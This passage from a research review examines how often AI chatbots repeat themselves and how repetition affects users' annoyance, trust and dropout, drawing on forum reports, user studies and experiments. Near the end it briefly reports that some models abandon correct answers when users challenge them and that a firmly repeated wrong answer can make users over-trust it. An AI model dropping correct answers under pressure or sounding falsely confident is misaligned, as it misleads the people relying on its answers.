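Smaller reports differ on when repetition starts. On Hugging Face, Varkoyote, in *Repetition Issue*, complains of a model that reused the same expressions in every message from the beginning of a conversation. *Regression*, a post on Google's forum, describes a long role-play in a Gem in which Gemini repeated gestures and movements from the previous scene after the story had moved to a new one. Tappytoon's *The same type of story in the chat keeps repeating*, a help page for a service with character chats, tells users that staying on the same topic may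 lead to similar responses and advises them to introduce a new one, which may work but requires the user to supply the variety.

In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. The main topic was technical issues in 31.0% of the posts and risky or unwanted chatbot behaviour in 20.2%. Repetition comes up in both groups. One man who called his Replika companion his wife wrote that he hated how repetitive she seemed to get. The researchers did not count repetition separately, and their percentages are shares of posts, mostly from forums about Replika and Character.AI, not shares of conversations.

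### Why complaints don't give a rate

These reports establish that repetition happens with current models and that it can make a conversation useless. They can't show how often it happens, since hardly anyone opens a thread to say that a chatbot answered normally. If N is the number of conversations, r the share with repetition and c the share of affected users who complain, the number of complaints is

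$$K=N\,r\,c$$

Suppose a million conversations lead to 100 complaints. If one in ten affected users complains, 0.1% of the conversations were repetitive. If only one in a thousand does, the share is 10%. A forum thread gives at best a rough idea of the number of complaints, and outsiders don't know the number of conversations or what share of affected users complain. View counts don't help estimate how common repetition is, since many readers come to a thread because they have the same problem.

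Most failures seem to draw no complaint, even within the chat. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from the WildChat logs. Of the conversations where something went wrong, 79% contained no sign that the user had noticed, as did 50% of those with more than one user message. Users probably notice a repeated answer more often than a subtle factual error, so neither figure can be used as an estimate of c.

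### Published rates

Potts and Sudhof also come closest to counting repeated answers in everyday use. One of their categories, the "death spiral", is a conversation in which the replies hardly change, however often the user asks again or points out the mistake. They describe it as infrequent, but their categories cover only failures that the user at least partly missed. If a user plainly objected to the repetition and the conversation had no other hidden problem, it counts as a "visible" failure instead. The count would therefore tend to leave out the clearest cases, like the one in Cursor. The logs also date from 2023 and 2024 and contain replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

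Potts and Sudhof had newer models write new replies to 2,000 of the user messages. The label "repetition" applied to seven of the original replies (0.4%) and to none by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each conversation had only one user message, so the comparison doesn't measure repetition from one turn to the next.

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) studied whole conversations in *MEDAL*. They had language models play the user in six languages and talk to eight open chat models, and kept 35,927 dialogues. GPT-4.1 then marked a dialogue as repetitive if the chatbot unnecessarily repeated a point, phrase or idea "in a way that adds no value". This definition would cover the sleep tips from the invented conversation. The label comes from ABC-Eval, a scheme that Finch and colleagues published in 2023 with 400 dialogues by the chatbots of that time.

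MEDAL reports results for each model and language instead of one overall rate. Larger models were not much less repetitive than small ones, and MEDAL suggests that post-training data may matter more. The set-up probably hides some repetition, because another model monitored each dialogue and could end it, partly to stop it from becoming redundant. The simulated users were also cooperative and seldom pointed out a chatbot's faults, so the dialogues rarely show what happens after a complaint.

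The table compares the available figures. The first comes from *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer's post on Google's forum about reasoning that looped until it reached the maximum length.

| Source | What counts as repetition | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* | Endless loop in the reasoning | One request, with over 100 sent at once | 3–5% |
| Potts and Sudhof | AI label "repetition" | One reply to a single message | 0.4% (old models), 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
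| Huang and colleagues | Something harmful or wrong carried over from an old reply | One reply by GPT-5.2 | 14.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same wrong answer in all five turns | One mathematics problem the model never solved | about 70% |
| Zhan and colleagues | A tactic that reappears in the next reply | One tactic in the previous reply | 50–56% |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they are shares of different things: requests, replies, unsolved problems and tactics. Some requests may not be part of a conversation, such as when a developer sends a hundred at once. The definitions of repetition also differ, since new advice can count as a repeated tactic but not as a repeated answer.

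The amount of repetition a study finds also depends on who judges it. In MEDAL, human annotators agreed on whether a dialogue was repetitive in a little over 74% of cases, compared with more than 95% for false statements. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared human and AI judges on conversations in which language models wrote both sides. Human annotators marked an average of 18.4 turns as repetitive, OpenAI's o4-mini marked 23, and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 91, about five times as many as the humans.

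The same paper found that the models were especially repetitive when they wrote a conversation one turn at a time, as chatbots do. A presence penalty reduced the repetition only somewhat. But the models were imitating conversations between people, so these results don't show how often assistants repeat themselves either.

No study or system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often current assistants recycle suggestions in everyday use. An obvious way to measure this would be to take conversations in which a user asks for something different and have people judge whether the next reply offers it. If assistants recycled suggestions in 5% of such conversations, a random sample of about 1,800 would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Recent conversations are harder to get, because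 the companies hold them and the large public collections consist mostly of replies by older models.

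## How repetition affects users' trust and willingness to continue

MYLO (Manage Your Life Online) is a chatbot that asks young people questions to help them think through their problems. Its developers programmed it not to repeat a question for at least 20 exchanges. When Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tested it for *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, users still complained about repetition more than about anything else.

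MYLO is rule-based and does not use a language model. People wrote its questions in advance, and a program picks the next one based on key terms in the user's latest message and earlier users' ratings of each question. Someone who writes that they feel nervous might get the question "What do you do when you feel nervous?" In late 2023, 24 people aged 16 to 24 in Western Australia, all with experience of anxiety or depression, joined a four-week test. Thirteen of them gave interviews afterwards.

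Under the rule, no question should have come up twice in the 80 of 90 conversations where the user sent 20 messages or fewer. Participants objected instead to questions that were too similar, or that asked about something they had already explained. One 17-year-old described reacting to such a question with "I just told that".

MYLO bases each question on the latest message alone, so it can't take the user's earlier messages into account. Suppose a user answers the question about nerves by saying that they go for a walk, and later mentions being nervous about an exam. MYLO could then ask "How do you usually deal with nerves?", which the program would count as a new question even though the user has already answered it. The developers could prevent such near-duplicates by grouping questions with similar meanings and applying the 20-exchange rule to each group, but MYLO could still ask about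 something the user had mentioned without being asked.

### Annoyed users who still benefit

Annoyance, loss of trust and stopping can each occur without the others. Users may return to a chatbot that irritates them because it helps, or stop using one they like because their problem has gone away. Trust concerns whether people rely on what a chatbot tells them and whether they feel safe confiding in it.

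The MYLO study has good evidence that repetition annoys users. Repetitive or generic questions interrupted the conversation and made participants disengage. One participant said that such a question "jolted me backwards out of the conversation". Users rated 67 conversations, calling 37 unhelpful and 14 helpful.

Even so, the 13 people who completed the final survey rated their distress about their problems an average of 3.77 points lower than at the start, on a 20-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of them might have improved anyway, and people whom MYLO didn't help may have been more likely to drop out. But the result shows that users can complain about a chatbot even as their distress falls.

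The study provides less evidence about why people stopped. The number who completed the surveys fell from 24 at the start to 17 after one week and 13 after four. The largest drop came in the first week, when participants had to download MYLO and log in, so many of those who left may have seen few or none of its questions. The study did not measure trust.

Users who tested an earlier version of MYLO in 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, also complained about repetition, but six of the eight who gave interviews or joined focus groups would have recommended it to friends. A year later, participants were more reluctant to recommend it, and six of the 13 compared it with chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also found that it got in the way of their thinking and progress more, rating this 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 in 2022. People may tolerate repetition less once they know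 a chatbot that can follow a conversation. However, both groups were small, and the second used a revised version for twice as long.

### Complaints about language-model chatbots

Two interview studies found similar complaints about language-model chatbots, even though a language model can read the whole conversation and so should be better than MYLO at avoiding questions the user has already answered. Humphries, Msimango and colleagues tested a counselling chatbot with transgender women and men who have sex with men at a clinic in South Africa (*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, 2026). Zhang, Zayed and colleagues gave young adults a chatbot called TrueBalance to use at home (*Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, 2025).

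| | Counselling chatbot | TrueBalance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mental-health support for people using HIV services | Conversations about body image |
| Language model | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
| Participants | 44, aged 18–29 | 15, aged 22–30 |
| Use | One session of 20–30 minutes | One week, 933 messages in total |
| Feedback | 10 interviews, and four focus groups with the other 34 | Interviews before and after |

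Participants at the clinic liked the counselling chatbot overall, especially its privacy and convenience. But one said in a focus group that it "kept on asking the same questions over and over again", even after they had answered. Another said it gave the same response whatever concern they raised. A third accepted that a counsellor has to ask follow-up questions but also wanted suggestions from the chatbot.

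The design may have contributed. Five programs, each following a different approach such as psychoanalysis or cognitive behavioural therapy, processed every message, and a sixth combined their responses. One participant described getting three major questions at once. If several programs generated similar questions, the combined reply could easily include more than one of them, though the study did not test this.

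Humphries and colleagues conclude that repetition, like slow and unspecific replies, made the chatbot less acceptable. They could not observe whether repetition made people stop using it, because each participant had only one session, with a staff member on hand to help. The 34 people in the focus groups had also received counselling from a person, which gave them a demanding standard to compare the chatbot with.

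Users in the TrueBalance study decided for themselves when to chat, so it was possible to observe whether they stopped. Repetitive replies were a common concern, and use declined during the week, but participants often attributed the decline to running out of things to discuss. One said she wouldn't know how to start again after a conversation ended. Others found the messages too long. The participant who called the replies "a bit repetitive" thought this might be because her topics were related, and she also praised the chatbot's empathy.

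Several of these complaints are about chatbots that seem to ignore what users have said. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* (2026) describes the same frustration without repeated questions. The researchers used a stress-management chatbot themselves for four weeks. They rarely doubted the quality of its exercises, but grew frustrated because the moods and reflections they recorded seemed to have no effect. A short reference to something they had said earlier might have been enough. This suggests that a chatbot can ask a similar question again if it shows that it remembers the first answer: "You said that walking helps with your nerves. Did it help before the exam?"

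### Do complaints go with dropping out?

Complaints about repetition are older than language-model chatbots. In *Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots*, Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 studies from 2019 or earlier, 32 of which used rule-based chatbots. Seven studies found that the responses were repetitive, and in one of these, users said the repetition made the chatbot look less real. The review does not show how common the problem was in the other 30 studies, whose researchers may not have asked about it.

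In a later review, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) call repetitive and inflexible content the most common barrier to keeping people engaged. They examined 31 randomized trials with teenagers and young adults. Eighteen tested rule-based chatbots, ten tested chatbots that chose replies from a database, and only three tested chatbots that generated their own text.

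Their own lists of trials do not support a simple link. Users complained of repetitive or rigid replies in ten trials, and in 17 trials more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. Matching the two lists gives this result:

| | Trials | More than 20% dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints of repetitive or rigid replies | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| No such complaints reported | 21 | 13 (62%) |

High dropout was less common in the trials with complaints, but this doesn't mean that repetition keeps people interested. Seventeen of the 21 trials in the second row reported no open-ended feedback, so their users may have had the same complaint without anyone recording it. The trials also lasted from a few minutes to four months, and users have more time to drop out of the longer ones. The comparison shows that counting complaints is a poor way to find out why users leave. Zhan and colleagues found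 a more direct link, between repeated tactics and less willingness to return, but it is also only a correlation.

### Reducing repetition on purpose

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) varied how much chatbots repeated themselves in small talk and measured how people responded. The chatbots were neural networks trained on Twitter messages and then on conversations in which two people with invented personalities get to know each other. They generated their own text, as current chat models do, but were far smaller and simpler.

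The basic model often repeated phrases from its earlier replies. To reduce this, See and colleagues changed the score of each possible next word w:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log P(w)+\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

P(w) is the model's probability for the word. Each f is a feature of the word, and λ sets how much that feature counts. One feature was 1 if the word would complete a word pair from an earlier reply, and 0 otherwise. A negative λ for that feature works like OpenAI's penalties, but on repeated pairs instead of single tokens. An infinitely negative λ rules the word out. Other features covered word pairs within the same reply, pairs the user had written, and single words that carry content.

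More than 100 people recruited online tested each of 28 versions of a chatbot. Each person chatted for six turns and then rated the conversation. Reducing repetition improved the ratings for every aspect of quality: avoiding repetition, interest, making sense, fluency, listening, asking questions, seeming human and enjoyment. All except seeming human came close to the ratings for real people. Raters preferred a setting strong enough to make the chatbot repeat word pairs less often than people do.

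The size of the improvement partly reflects how repetitive the basic model was, so a current assistant that rarely repeats its own phrases has less to gain from the same change. The ratings also do not directly measure whether users would stop early, since everyone was supposed to complete six turns. See and colleagues did not ask about trust.

The control on word pairs also made the model ask fewer questions than intended. See and colleagues had trained the model to ask a chosen proportion of questions. At the highest setting, every reply should have contained one, but with the repetition control only about 80% did, because the control blocked pairs that many questions use, such as "do you" and "what is". When the researchers used the word-pair feature only to choose between finished replies, 99.5% contained a question.

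This version repeated the same move, asking a question, at almost every turn, yet only 11.9% of raters said that it asked too many. They enjoyed conversations most when about 66% of replies contained a question, more than twice the 29% in the human conversations. They enjoyed constant questions less, even though few complained. See and colleagues warn that people who have been told to get to know each other may welcome questions that would be tiresome elsewhere. The test was also short, at six turns. MYLO also asked only questions, but its users discussed real problems and had about four conversations each.

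### More engagement, worse behaviour

The 2012 review *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change* describes a trial of FitTrack, an early computer coach that encouraged people to exercise. Users found the coach's repetitiveness annoying. Sedentary participants were at first more active with a coach than without one, but their activity fell after the programme ended. FitTrack's designers suggested that longer use might prevent this decline, which would require a coach that people could tolerate for longer.

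Bickmore and colleagues (2010) then made a coach's dialogue less repetitive and had the coach tell stories. According to the review, this had a positive effect on long-term engagement but a negative effect on users' actual behaviour. The more entertaining conversations may have distracted users from exercise, or repeating the same simple instruction may make it easier to follow. The review summarises the study in one sentence, which does not favour either explanation or separate the effect of the stories from that of the less repetitive dialogue.

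The result is a reason not to judge a health chatbot by how much people use it. It also shows the value of long experiments, which have been rare. In 2020 the survey *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* found only four papers that explicitly studied long-term engagement, including one by Bickmore and colleagues. It treated an interaction as long-term once the novelty had worn off. By that standard, six turns of small talk or half an hour at a clinic can't show how people react to a chatbot they have used for months.

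### When users want the same thing again

People often want repetition when they are practising. Someone who uses a breathing exercise every night would not want a chatbot to change the count each time. In the studies that Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues reviewed, users found chatbots useful for rehearsing conversations in private and preparing for job interviews. They also said that chatbots helped them keep new skills in mind and that daily check-ins made them feel accountable. TrueBalance users exchanged 49 messages about practising gratitude and 34 about meditation, two activities that people normally repeat.

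Consistency can also be reassuring. Some of the satisfied users in the review by Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues liked that a chatbot's feedback agreed with their therapist's recommendations, and others liked its consistent voice and tone. A chatbot that changed its advice just to avoid repeating itself would lose this advantage. If a cool bedroom is still the best suggestion for the user who can't sleep, a different one would help them less.

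Feng and colleagues found that chatbots which sent check-in reminders improved health behaviour more than those which didn't (p = 0.02). The analysis covered only six trials, and reminders weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the chatbots could explain the result. A reminder also arrives at a new time, when the user may have forgotten or not yet acted, whereas a recycled suggestion often comes seconds after the user has asked for something else.

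A repeated question can also help. One MYLO user was sometimes frustrated by requests to write more when they had nothing to add, but at other times the same kind of request helped them see that a problem was more complicated than they had thought. Some users of the counselling chatbot in South Africa wanted more repetition of one kind, a greeting every morning. They also wanted the chatbot to remember earlier conversations, so they were hoping for a familiar routine with new content.

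### Mannerisms and heavy use

In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher known as roon argued that heavy use makes a model's mannerisms grating. On this view, annoyance depends on how often a person has seen a phrase across all their conversations, as well as within one. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one reply out of 20. Someone who reads ten replies a week will see it about once every two weeks, while someone who reads 200 replies a day will see it about ten times a day, even if it never occurs twice in the same chat.

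The argument is plausible, and it would explain why people who build or test models complain about habits that occasional users hardly notice. It would also make annoyance hard to detect in short studies, because raters who talk to a model for six turns may enjoy an opening line that would irritate them after a month.

Heavy users differ from other people in more than how often they see a model's repeated phrases. Many use the model for demanding work, where an unnecessary phrase wastes time, and people who can't stand its style may switch before they become heavy users. Familiarity can also make a habit easier to ignore, as it does with a colleague's favourite expressions. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and vary how often a phrase appears. Even that study would measure only annoyance, and a person can be tired of a model's style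 and still trust its answers.

### Little evidence about trust

The interviews at the South African clinic contain the most detailed discussion of trust, which has almost nothing to do with repetition. Participants trusted the counselling chatbot because they expected it to keep their secrets, knew the organisations behind it and thought its information was accurate. One would have trusted its accuracy "pretty much 100%". Another did not trust it, because it was not a qualified psychologist or counsellor. Humphries and colleagues discuss repetition separately, as a performance problem that made the chatbot less useful.

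Zhang and colleagues come closer to linking repetition with trust in their TrueBalance study. They recommend changes to prevent repetition, and write that stable responses that take account of the conversation are important for people to see a chatbot as trustworthy. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure trust in TrueBalance, and the participants who complained about repetition did not say they trusted it less.

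When repetition makes a chatbot look like a machine, it may spoil the conversation without making the user trust the chatbot less. One MYLO user said that a badly chosen question reminded them "that this is just a computer". But some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. A MYLO user felt more comfortable without someone looking them in the eye, and a TrueBalance user said she would hold back more with a human. In the experiment by See and colleagues, people enjoyed the less repetitive chatbot nearly as much as a human partner, although it seemed much less human.

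The effect on trust probably depends on what the chatbot repeats. If it asks again about something the user has just explained, the user has reason to doubt that it is using their answers. If it repeats a miscalculated bedtime after the user objects, they have reason to doubt its arithmetic. If it repeats a correct answer after an objection, they should trust it more, since some models abandon correct answers when users challenge them.

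Users often can't tell whether a chatbot that repeats its answer is right or wrong. When challenged on word problems, GPT-4o stood by nearly all its right answers but also most of its wrong ones. At those rates, if 90% of its first answers are right, an answer it repeats after a challenge is right at most 93% of the time, so the repetition should raise the user's confidence only slightly. If the chatbot sounds firm, the user's confidence could rise much more, and the repetition would then do harm by making the user trust the answer too much.

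Questionnaires alone would not show how repetition affects trust, because people may say they distrust a chatbot but follow its advice anyway. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a repetitive or a varied chatbot with equally accurate answers, then record which of its later recommendations they accept. Some of those recommendations should be wrong, to distinguish justified trust from blind trust.

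### What users do when a chatbot repeats itself

Users can put up with repetition, rephrase their request, object, start again, switch to another product or give up. The studies here describe some of these reactions but do not measure how often each one occurs.

In *Conversational Physical Activity Coaches for Spanish and English Speaking Women* (2021), Figueroa, Luo and colleagues had 18 women exchange text messages with a scripted exercise-coaching chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes. Many of the English speakers had to restart the conversation because the chatbot did not recognise what they had written. One typed a long message and received the opening greeting again. The English speakers were still satisfied overall, and some preferred the chatbot to a researcher who had pretended to be one, partly because it replied faster.

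Rephrasing makes sense with a scripted program, because it may recognise a different word. A language model has usually interpreted the original words correctly, so a user who wants another sleep tip may get further by naming what to avoid, as in "no more advice about screens, temperature or breathing". The programmer who used Cursor objected openly but kept getting the same answer. Potts and Sudhof found in the WildChat logs that many users don't object when a conversation goes wrong.

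Some people look elsewhere while they are still using the first chatbot. One MYLO user had expected something more like ChatGPT and wanted time-management strategies, which MYLO could not provide because it only asks questions. Another participant in that study found MYLO so unhelpful during periods of anxiety and low mood that they went back to their usual sources of support. They said it lacked advice and proper conversation, so a decision to go elsewhere need not be a reaction to repetition.

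It is even harder to tell why users leave when they don't give a reason. A user who stops replying after the fourth set of sleep tips may have fallen asleep or lost patience with the chatbot.
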